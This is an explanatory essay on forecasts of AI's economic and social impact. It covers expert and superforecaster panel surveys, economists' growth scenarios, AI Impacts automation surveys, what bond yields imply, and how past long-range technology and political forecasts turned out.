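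Most people's forecasts changed little between the two rounds. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than a level and 11% lowered it by that much. The share of experts who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters most often chose level 7 in 2025 and level 8 in 2026, when 43% chose it. AI's test scores rose sharply in the nine months between rounds, so most panel members had probably either expected such progress or didn't think it revealed much about AI's effect on society.

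Reports on two later rounds include forecasts for 2100, though they don't repeat the Richter question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from June and July 2026, the median expert expected American life expectancy, now 79, to reach 95 in 2100 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 85 if it is slow. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers AI-related catastrophes in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. The median expert gave a 10% chance of one by 2100 after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress.

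An extra ten years of life or a catastrophe would be a major development even if output hardly changed. But these forecasts compare rapid AI progress with slow progress, not with a world without AI. The panel also expected life satisfaction to be barely higher in 2040 than now, however fast AI advances, so a major development need not make people feel better off.

The median expert on the panel gave an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, using the institute's demanding definition. If they do agree, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. If one person held these median views, their overall chance of AGI by 2050 would be 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and it would reach 50% only around 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

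### Economists' growth forecasts

For a March 2026 paper, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected American output to grow by 2.5% a year. Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run.

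Respondents also made forecasts for three scenarios of AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and can control robots in any home or factory. An ability counted only if AI could do the task as cheaply and reliably as a person. On average, economists put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4%.

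Even in the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of only 3.5% a year, and the experts as a whole expected about 4%. They also expected the share of American adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI causing about half of the fall. Growth of 3.5% instead of 2% from 2030 to 2050 would make output about a third larger. That is a major effect by historical standards, but 3.5% is far below the 30% a year of explosive growth. According to Karger and colleagues, Erdil and Besiroglu gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI can broadly replace human labour.

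Economists explained their forecasts by citing slow adoption, an ageing population, government intervention, shortages of infrastructure and the record of earlier general-purpose technologies. Slow adoption explains low growth in 2032 better than in 2050, because by 2050 firms would have had twenty years to adopt machines that do most work as cheaply as people. The argument that slow tasks hold back growth is also weaker in the rapid scenario, because its robots could do many of those tasks. Some respondents may not have taken the scenario literally, or may have expected governments to restrict such machines. Karger and colleagues found that economists' ordinary forecasts were fairly close together, but their forecasts for the rapid scenario varied much more.

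In the panel survey of June and July 2026, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. For developing economies, the median was close to 6%, compared with 4.4% in 2025. Some respondents thought robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close off poor countries' usual route out of poverty. The 5% figure is higher than the earlier survey's figure of about 4%, but the two surveys covered different people and countries, so the difference may not reflect a change of opinion.

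Karger and colleagues asked about scenarios, which let them separate disagreement about how likely rapid AI progress is from disagreement about how it would affect growth. Suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 20% chance and expect 2% growth without it. If one expects 3% growth with rapid progress and the other expects 8%, their overall forecasts are 2.2% and 3.2%. Another pair might agree that growth would be 6% with rapid progress and 2% without it, but put the chance of rapid progress at 10% and 30%. Their forecasts are then 2.4% and 3.2%. The experts' long-run disagreements were mostly about how rapid progress would affect growth, so better evidence about AI's abilities probably won't settle them.

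### AI researchers' forecasts of automation

The longest series of expert forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research project that surveys researchers who have published at leading machine learning conferences. It asks when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people ("high-level machine intelligence"), and when they could do the same for every occupation ("full automation of labour"). The table gives the years by which the respondents' combined forecasts gave each a 50% chance.

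| Fieldwork | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The forecast date for machines being able to do every task barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved thirteen years closer in the next sixteen months, which included ChatGPT's release. A further survey in December 2024 brought the date forward again, to 2042. The 2023 survey covered six conferences and journals instead of two, so its respondents were not quite comparable with earlier ones, but the 2024 forecast moved in the same direction, so opinion probably did change.

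The gap between the two columns is very hard to justify. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be the same or earlier, but in 2023 it was 69 years later. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND drafted largely by language models, attributes the later date to the time businesses need to adopt AI. But AI Impacts told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, so adoption can explain the gap only if respondents ignored that instruction.

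Respondents may well have interpreted the two questions differently, since "occupation" suggests employers, customers and laws, while "task" might suggest something more like a benchmark question. People asked about every occupation had also just considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Different random groups received the two questions, so most respondents never had to reconcile the two answers. This is a framing effect, a difference in answers that comes from the wording rather than from what the respondents know. In 2023 the wording determined whether the combined forecast fell before the middle of this century or after its end.

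Smaller changes in wording also matter. AI Impacts asked some people for the year by which an event would have a 50% chance of happening, and others for its chance of happening within a fixed number of years, such as twenty. The second group tended to give later forecasts. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts forecasts for the same definition by ten to fifteen years. The absolute dates are therefore weak evidence, but changes over time are better evidence because AI Impacts asks much the same questions each time, so the wording should have a similar effect.

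Small changes in opinion can still cause large moves in the 50% date. AI Impacts fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. If the average probability rises by only 0.2 percentage points a year near 50%, raising everyone's probability by 5 points brings the 50% date forward by 25 years. That may explain why the forecast for occupations moved later by 26 years and then earlier by 48. An average of 50% by 2047 could also come from half the researchers giving a probability of 90% and the other half 10%, so it doesn't show that the typical researcher is undecided.

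Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power put AGI in the 2030s, earlier than the researchers do. They consider the shift towards earlier dates more convincing because several methods show it. This agreement lends the shift some support, but the methods are less independent than they look. Researchers, traders and the people who build forecasting models are influenced by the same releases of new AI systems, and many read one another's forecasts.

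### Who answers, and who pays

Most people who receive these surveys do not reply. In AI Impacts' first three surveys, between 15% and 21% of the researchers contacted replied. Of the 4,013 people on LEAP's lists of potential members in computer science, economics, industry and policy, 280 (about 7%) completed at least one survey. If half of all experts expected AI to have a very large impact, and they were twice as likely to reply as the other half, two-thirds of the replies would come from them.

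To reduce this problem, the institute gives more weight to respondents from underrepresented groups, adjusting for age, experience, work at a leading AI laboratory and ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI risk. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that the weights barely changed the results. Weighting can't correct for differences that nobody recorded. If the economists who reply are more impressed by AI than other economists of the same age and background, the weighted result will still be too high.

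Some respondents also gain from high expectations. Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, and academics who study AI find it easier to get grants when people think it matters. Open Philanthropy, which had long made AI risk a priority, funded both the panel and the survey by Karger and colleagues. But the panel's forecasts differed only slightly between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, and were much more cautious than those of AI company heads. Superforecasters, most of whom have no career in AI, gave nearly the same probabilities for levels 8 and 9 as the experts did. Self-interest is therefore unlikely to explain most of the 70%.

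The agreement is weaker evidence that the 70% figure is right. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions that mostly resolved within a year or so, and they read much of the same material as the experts. The institute rewards accuracy on questions that resolve soon, but it can't yet reward accuracy about 2100. The panel has also underestimated AI progress at least once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% on a hard programming benchmark for 2026, and that GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

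Short summaries can also distort results. Good Judgment, the company that supplied the panel's superforecasters, complains in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that a post about when AI would beat them left out the nuance of the full report. The company has an interest in how people compare its forecasters with AI, but an earlier mistake shows that such summaries need checking.

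In LEAP's first round, the institute asked experts what percentage of panel members would choose each of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" at the end of 2030 as the best description of AI progress. The average expert's answer for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute reported as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But an expert certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" and 77% "moderate" would give the same answer, while seeing no chance that "rapid" will be the panel's main choice. Panel members could also choose "rapid" as the best description without believing that everything in it had happened.

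After critics pointed this out, the institute changed the wording to say that the average expert expects 23% of panel members to choose "rapid". The mistake doesn't affect the Richter results, because members gave probabilities for those levels directly. The AGI forecast gives the probability that most of the panel will *agree* that AGI exists, which could happen some years before or after a system meets the definition.

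### What bond yields can show

Investors lose money when they are wrong, so some economists trust prices more than surveys. In a simple model of saving that goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey, expected growth affects the interest rate:

r = d + g × s

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), d is how strongly people prefer spending now to spending later, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, and s is how much they dislike consuming far more at one time than at another. People who expect to be much richer in 2050 have little reason to save for it and may want to borrow, so lenders can charge higher interest.

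Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used real interest rates to infer whether markets expect transformative AI, in a 2023 essay and a later paper, "Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates". They argued that people have little reason to save if they expect AI to cause either explosive growth or extinction, so either expectation should raise rates. They also found that long-term real rates tend to be higher when forecasters expect faster growth. Thirty-year real rates in the United States were only about 1.6% at the end of 2022, so they concluded that markets didn't expect transformative AI within thirty years.

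Suppose d is 1% and s is 1. If everyone expects growth of 2% a year, r = 1 + 2 × 1 = 3%. If everyone is certain that growth will be 2% a year for ten years and then 30% a year for twenty, growth averages about 20% a year, and a thirty-year bond should yield about 21%. Real yields on thirty-year American government bonds were roughly 2.5% for most of 2025, so investors were clearly not certain of explosive growth by the 2050s.

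However, they could have thought it fairly possible. The table applies the same assumptions to investors who assign different probabilities to that explosive path and otherwise expect 2% growth.

| Chance of explosive growth | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 100% | 21% |

On the explosive path, people end up over 200 times richer, so the money from a bond is worth almost nothing to them. Investors who give that path a 10% chance value the bond almost entirely for what it would be worth in the other 90% of cases, and pay about 10% less for it. Over thirty years, that discount adds only about 0.35 percentage points to the yearly yield. A 10% chance of extinction would have about the same effect.

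An increase of that size is easy to miss. Thirty-year real yields in the United States rose by about two percentage points during 2022, mostly before ChatGPT's release, as the Federal Reserve raised interest rates to fight inflation. Government borrowing, ageing populations and demand for safe assets also affect yields. Bond prices are therefore good evidence that investors were not confident of explosive growth, but they reveal little about whether investors saw a 10% chance of it. They are even less useful for testing whether machine learning will be a major development in the ordinary sense. If investors expected it to add half a percentage point to growth, the yield in the example would rise by only half a point.

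Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tried to isolate AI's effect on American bond yields in "Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?" (2025). They found that long-term yields typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model like Ramsey's, this means investors expected less growth than before, or saw less chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or extraordinary abundance.

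This result is surprising, but it doesn't show that investors expect little from AI. Prices react only to the part of a release that investors hadn't expected, so yields could fall after an impressive model if they had expected an even better one. There were also few major releases in those two years, and other economic news came out in the weeks after each one.

Another objection is that the simple rule leaves out risk, which could keep yields low even when people expect very high growth. People who fear that AI will take their jobs may save more, which pushes yields down. The same could happen if most of the gains went to a few owners of AI companies while most savers expected little for themselves.

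Even investors who expect explosive growth may not bet on it. They could borrow at today's low rates or bet that bond prices will fall, but they might wait decades for the profit and would receive it when they were already rich. After human extinction, nobody could collect it. Chow and colleagues reply that an investor needn't wait that long, because yields should rise as soon as other investors adopt the same view. This is a good reply if others will do so soon, but an investor who expects them to do so only in 2040 could lose money for years first.

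These problems also affect share prices. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises the interest rate that investors use to convert those profits into today's money. When s is 1, as in the example, the two effects cancel out for a share in the whole economy. A high price for one AI company may mean only that investors expect it to take profits from other companies. Bonds have fixed payments, but American inflation-linked bonds last no more than thirty years and the longest British ones about fifty, so their prices don't directly show what investors expect for the last decades of the century.

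## How past long-range technology forecasts turned out

It will take decades to find out whether the panels are right about 2050 or 2100, but forecasts from the 1960s about the year 2000 are old enough to check. Researchers have graded several collections of them, and some 25-year political forecasts. The share that came true ranges from 6% to 86%, and much of that variation comes from how people chose the forecasts and how strictly they graded them.

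### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser 2016) describes how Richard Albright graded the list in 2002. Eight experts rated each forecast from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, to 5, for one that made them wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. A 3 meant the innovation hadn't happened yet but still might. About 45% of the forecasts had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

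This rule is fairly strict. If five experts gave a forecast a 2 and the other three gave it a 3, the average would be 2.375 and the forecast would fail, even though most of the panel thought it had come true. The experts also differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted, and disagreed most about vague ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and the widespread use of computers in business. The worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright's experts accepted about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications, but fewer than half in every other field. He thought this was because computing was already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. This is mildly encouraging for forecasts about machine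 learning, which also depends on the cost of computing.

Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. They wrote that they would agree with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected 90–95% of the innovations to arrive. He supports this reading with a second list in their book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, on which they would have bet at odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1. Those odds correspond to probabilities between 17% and 83%, so they should have given every innovation on the main list a probability above 83%. The inference is reasonable, although Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

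The usual way to score probabilities is the Brier score:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Here f is the probability the forecaster gave an event, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance would have had an average score of 0.45 × 0.1² + 0.55 × 0.9² = 0.45. Someone who knew nothing and gave each a 50% chance would have scored 0.25.

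But Karnofsky (2022), in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, thinks that forecasters' overconfidence, though real, doesn't show they were unable to make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of coming true. He points out that people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right while presenting them as near certainties. We can't test this for the 100 innovations because nobody in 1967 asked other informed people how likely the innovations seemed.

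### Why most old forecasts are hard to grade

Shannon Fye and colleagues (2013) examined which features of technology forecasts were associated with accuracy and found a clear effect only for the method and the time horizon. Forecasts were more accurate when they used quantitative methods or had shorter horizons. Experts were relatively good at predicting whether something would happen and worse at predicting when. Fye and colleagues also concluded that long-term forecasts had done worse than random guesses, a finding that the philosopher Christian Tarsney cites in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*.

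That conclusion depends on what counts as a random guess. If a forecast is right when it falls within five years of the true date, a date picked at random from a 20-year period will often be right, but one from a 100-year period will be right only about 10% of the time. Muehlhauser doesn't find the study's version of random guessing convincing. He commissioned a follow-up on forecasts of ten years or more. Carie Mullins registered its plan in advance and completed it in 2018, but Muehlhauser found its results hard to learn from too.

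Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) were more positive. They graded 1990s forecasts of military technology in 2020 and judged their accuracy to be quite high, especially for technologies that gather and process information. Karnofsky reports overall accuracy of 76% and 37% for two of the studies in Muehlhauser's review. Forecasters can score highly by making easy predictions, so, as Karnofsky says, such numbers are difficult to interpret without knowing how hard the forecasts were.

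Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, explains why he learned so little from these studies. Many of the original forecasts are too vague to grade. He contrasts these examples:

- Someone forecast in 1972 that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. Someone else forecast in 1980 that world population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. Anyone can check both numbers.
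- Forecasters wrote in 1964 that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, and that automation would have advanced by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Nobody can grade these without first deciding what "reliable" and "high-IQ" mean.

Scoring even a precise forecast requires a rule for how close is close enough. The forecast of 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2000 was less than 3% too high, since the actual level was about 370. But the level was already about 327 in 1972, so the forecast implied a rise of about 53, nearly a quarter more than the actual rise of about 43.

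Sometimes a forecast is clear but the data needed to check it are missing. When Mullins checked a 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, counts were available only for other years. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration (whether the things they called 80% likely happened 80% of the time). They had little reason to be careful, since even in the most prominent exercises nobody seems to have planned to check the results. When one forecasting method did better than another, the studies could seldom show why, because nobody had assigned the methods at random.

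The claim that machine learning will be one of the century's major developments resembles the forecast about high-IQ machines more than the one about carbon dioxide, because someone will have to judge whether it came true. Even for the Forecasting Research Institute's Richter question, somebody in 2040 will have to judge which level AI has reached.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems by writing precise questions, asking for probabilities and planning from the start to score the forecasts. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reported that experts' accuracy declined towards chance when they forecast three to five years ahead, and that they had trouble beating simple extrapolation from how often similar events had happened. The book is often cited as proof that nobody can forecast more than a few years ahead. In 2015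 Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or the economy ten years ahead, apart from the obvious and some lucky hits.

Although the experts' accuracy fell towards chance, Tarsney notes that it was still significantly better than chance at five years. Muehlhauser found that the decline was smaller than people's descriptions had led him to assume. Only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due by 2005, so Tetlock had almost no data on longer horizons.

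Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, which first appeared in 2023, scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups had estimated the chance that each of 21 countries or groups would openly become a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. The 1997 group had also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change or regions would secede. People counted as experts if they had worked professionally on the subject.

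The table gives their average Brier scores. The third column shows the score from always answering "no change". The fourth shows the score from always giving the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Always "no change" | True frequency | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
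| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecast errors grew with time, but even at 25 years people did better than someone who knew only how often the events actually happened. When a country did become a nuclear power within 25 years, experts had given that an average chance of 72%, compared with 52% from non-experts. When it didn't happen, the averages were 9% for experts and 13% for non-experts. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006.

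Expertise made no difference to the forecasts about borders. A published reply, *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), suggests that because nuclear weapons are a technical subject, a well-informed outsider will almost certainly miss something important. Forecasting border disputes may depend less on technical knowledge. If this is right, specialists should have a greater advantage in forecasting what machine learning systems will be able to do than in forecasting how governments, firms and workers will respond.

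The study is small, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge its weaknesses. The nuclear results depend on just three countries. The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could only answer in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of the answers were zero. Tetlock had also chosen things that change slowly, to give the forecasters a better chance of being right. The results refute the claim that nobody can ever forecast 25 years ahead, but they don't show that people can usually do it.

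Averaging many people's forecasts improved accuracy most for predictions 25 years ahead, probably because individual errors are larger that far out and partly cancel. This is a reason to prefer a panel's average to any single member's forecast, even an eminent one's.

Tetlock also asked the 1997 group for the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat. The experts' average was 5% within ten years and 40% within a hundred, and the non-experts' averages were 13% and 42%. If the risk is the same every year, the chance over T years is

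1 − (1 − f)^T

where f is the yearly risk. A risk of 0.5% a year gives about 5% over ten years and 39% over a hundred, so the experts' two answers fit together. The non-experts' 13% over ten years would imply about 75% over a hundred. They may have expected the world to become safer, but people in the study generally raised their answers too little as the period got longer.

The experts scored better than the non-experts over the first 25 years, but both groups gave nearly the same answer for the whole century. Knowing who had forecast well therefore didn't help with the century-long question, which nobody can score until 2097.

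### Science fiction writers and futurists

Karnofsky wanted a sample of technology forecasters who weren't famous for having been right. He chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein because people call them the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction, and asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade their predictions. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction and none of their fiction. It marked each prediction about technology as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on).

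The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead and leaves out ambiguous ones. Difficult predictions are those rated 4 or 5. The fourth column is the second minus the third, and covers predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture.

| Writer | All | What technology could do | Economy and culture | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
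| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Karnofsky calls Asimov's record impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad. In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 people would read documents on the screens of their phones, and that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky argues that if casual guesses by novelists did this well, careful modern work on AI deserves to be taken seriously. Even a 50% chance of being right would be enough to support his argument that people should give AI much more attention.

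The software engineer Dan Luu reached the opposite conclusion in a long review the same year. According to *Dan Luu on futurist predictions*, he started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and looked at those whose predictions were old enough to evaluate. Linch (2022) summarises Luu as finding that their record is quite bad, and that this counts against current attempts to predict humanity's problems decades ahead.

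Part of the disagreement comes from whose predictions Luu and Karnofsky examined. Luu's futurists became well known for predicting the future, and bold predictions attract more attention than cautious ones. Karnofsky's writers were well known for their stories. Neither group is a random sample of people who thought about technology, and neither closely resembles a modern panel of experts who give probabilities.

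The measured accuracy of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions depends heavily on how they are graded. Luu traces a widely repeated claim that 86% of them were accurate. The 86% includes 115 of 147 predictions graded as correct and 12 graded as "essentially correct", meaning they were off by a year or two. Without those 12, the figure falls to 78%. Karnofsky cites other people's assessments of predictions that Kurzweil published in 1999. Of the predictions about 2009, roughly as many were judged true as false. Of those about 2019, 52% were judged flatly false, and the false and weakly false ones outnumbered the true and weakly true ones by almost three to one. Karnofsky still rates Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", which Luu disputes.

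The way ambiguous predictions are counted can change a score substantially. The graders found 14 of Asimov's 66 predictions ambiguous. His score is 44% if they are left out, 35% if they count as wrong and 56% if they count as right. Many of the predictions also had no date, so Arb filled one in using the average of the same writer's dated predictions.

Some of the clear verdicts are debatable too. In 1949 Heinlein predicted that space travel would come in much less than fifty years. Arb marked this as incorrect, and a reader of Karnofsky's essay objected. People first flew in space in 1961 and landed on the Moon in 1969, so the prediction was wrong only if Heinlein meant travel by ordinary passengers. Gavin Leech, who worked on the grading, writes that he often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under a different name, so a less patient grader would have marked those claims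 wrong.

Karnofsky and Luu also have no agreed standard for a good score. If well-informed people at the time would have given Asimov's predictions an average chance of 20%, getting 44% right shows considerable foresight. If they would have said 60%, he did worse than they would have expected. Arb's difficulty ratings are meant to address this, but the graders assigned them decades later, when it is hard to forget what happened.

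The scores support Karnofsky's modest claim that thoughtful people aren't clueless about technology several decades ahead, but they don't justify much confidence in any particular prediction, which is closer to Luu's point. The difference between the third and fourth columns may matter more than either point. All three writers did better at predicting what technology could do (51% right overall) than at predicting how it would interact with the economy or culture (35%). *Futurism's Track Record*, which draws on many old predictions, reports the same impression that futurists were often right about what would be feasible, too optimistic about when, and poor at foreseeing the social consequences.

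A forecast that machine learning will be important is partly about social consequences, so it belongs more to the weaker group. But it is much less specific than a forecast of hovering cars, which makes it easier to get right. Someone who predicted in 1964 only that computers would be very important by 2014 would have been correct without foreseeing any particular product.

### How errors grow with time

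Forecasts of costs are easier to study than lists of inventions, because there is a number for every year. In "How Predictable Is Technological Progress?" (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond used the past costs of 53 technologies to work out how fast forecasting errors should grow. In the simplest version of their model, the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed trend plus a random shock. The forecaster estimates the trend from m past yearly changes and extends it t years into the future. The error then has a variance of

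K² × (t + t²/m)

where K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks. The first term, t, is there because each future year adds a new shock. The second is there because the forecaster has slightly misjudged the trend. That mistake has a variance of K²/m, and it repeats every year, so after t years the variance is t² times as large.

With 20 years of past changes, the bracket is 10 + 100/20 = 15 for a forecast ten years ahead and 74 + 5,476/20 ≈ 348 for one 74 years ahead, from 2026 to 2100. The typical error is proportional to the square root of the bracket, so it is about 4.8 times as large at 74 years as at ten. Nearly four-fifths of the variance at 74 years comes from misjudging the trend, so a longer record would help. With 74 years of past data instead of 20, the typical error at that range would be about a third smaller.

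If a cost has fallen by about 10% a year, with shocks of about 10% (K = 0.1), the forecast for ten years ahead is 35% of today's cost, and the true figure will typically be within a factor of 1.5 of that. The forecast for 2100 is about 1/2,400 of today's cost, with a typical error of a factor of 6.5, so the cost might be 1/370 of today's or 1/16,000. That range is too wide for planning a budget, but a forecaster can still be fairly sure that the change will be large, because even 1/370 is a fall of more than 99%.

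All of this assumes that the average trend stays the same for 74 years, and the formula has no term for the trend ending. Few technologies have cost records long enough to test that assumption. Steam power near cheap coal cost the same in 1830 as in 1800 and later became much cheaper, so an extrapolation from those thirty years would have predicted no change. Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows shocks to carry over from one year to the next, which makes the errors larger. Even a perfect forecast of the cost of computing wouldn't show how much machine learning will affect the economy.

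### Forecasts about AI

The most famous failures in AI forecasting were too optimistic. In 1965 the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 1985 they were still far from it. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did not beat the world champion until 1997, which was almost four times as long as they had predicted.

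Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Chris Olah, Dario Amodei, and Jacob Steinhardt* (2015) contains more cautious predictions. All three worked on machine learning, and Amodei, then at the Chinese company Baidu, later helped found Anthropic. The notes list 22 areas that might see particularly interesting progress over the next five years or so. Some of these predictions turned out very well. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and speech recognition improved greatly. The item "novel architectures" fits the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017.

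Other items took longer. One complaint in the notes was that users couldn't correct Apple's assistant Siri by telling it, for example, that they had asked for a flight to Bermuda, not New Jersey. Most people didn't have a system that could handle such a correction well until ChatGPT arrived in late 2022. Self-driving cars were carrying passengers without a driver by 2020, but only in a few places. The notes also list, as a more ambitious possibility, a machine learning system that manages a city's power grid.

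The three underestimated how soon some of the most important methods would matter. They expected learning from unlabelled data and reinforcement learning (learning which actions lead to rewards) to become more important later, once researchers had used up the easier gains from labelled examples. But DeepMind's AlphaGo used reinforcement learning to beat a leading Go player in 2016, and GPT-3 had learned from unlabelled text by 2020.

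They thought machines might take over parts of drug discovery, driving, laboratory experiments, programming and routine mathematics. Programming and mathematics now look like excellent choices, given the rise in test scores, while drug discovery has moved much more slowly. They also expected automating the last 10% of a task to bring far larger returns than the earlier steps, which fits what has since happened with self-driving cars.

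This conversation could easily score nearly 100%, because its notes list "likely and/or hoped for" progress without probabilities, and almost every area of machine learning saw something interesting in those five years. A stricter grader could mark the list down for including online dating alongside translation and new architectures, which mattered more. The conversation is good evidence that people close to the research could see roughly where progress was coming from, but weaker evidence that they could tell how large it would be.

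Sceptics have also made mistakes. In an April 2018 essay, "Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet", the Berkeley statistician Michael Jordan argued that researchers were very far from machines with human-like intelligence, and that building reliable systems out of data, computers and people was more urgent. His main example was a prenatal scan that suggested a high risk of Down syndrome. The risk estimate came from an older British study that used lower-resolution scanners, and Jordan concluded that the newer machine was probably showing harmless specks that the old ones couldn't detect.

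The title was a fair description of 2018, but the essay is harder to judge as a forecast because "very far" has no date. Four and a half years later, ChatGPT could hold a conversation on almost any subject, much sooner than most readers would have expected from his wording. His warning about unreliable systems has held up better. The sepsis tool that Narayanan and Kapoor describe failed in much the same way as the prenatal scan he described.

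A forecasting tournament in 2022 gives a much clearer result. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists and superforecasters spent four months exchanging arguments about threats to humanity. The specialists were more worried, especially about AI in the long run, and neither group changed the other's mind much. Participants also forecast nearer events, including whether by 2025 an AI system would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached that level, solving five of the six problems.

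The Brier scores are 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, close to the worst possible score of 1. A logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) when an event forecast with probability f happens, separates the groups more, with 3.8 for the superforecasters and 2.5 for the experts. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.7. Tetlock and colleagues recommend logarithmic scoring for rare and extreme events because it heavily penalises people who dismiss something that then happens. For ordinary forecasts, the two rules usually give similar results.

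One surprise doesn't prove that the forecasters were badly calibrated, since an event with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 times. But the expert panel's later forecast for a hard programming benchmark was also much too low, so the error doesn't look like just bad luck. Both forecasts were about what AI could do within a few years, so they don't show whether the same people are underestimating its effect on the economy by 2100.

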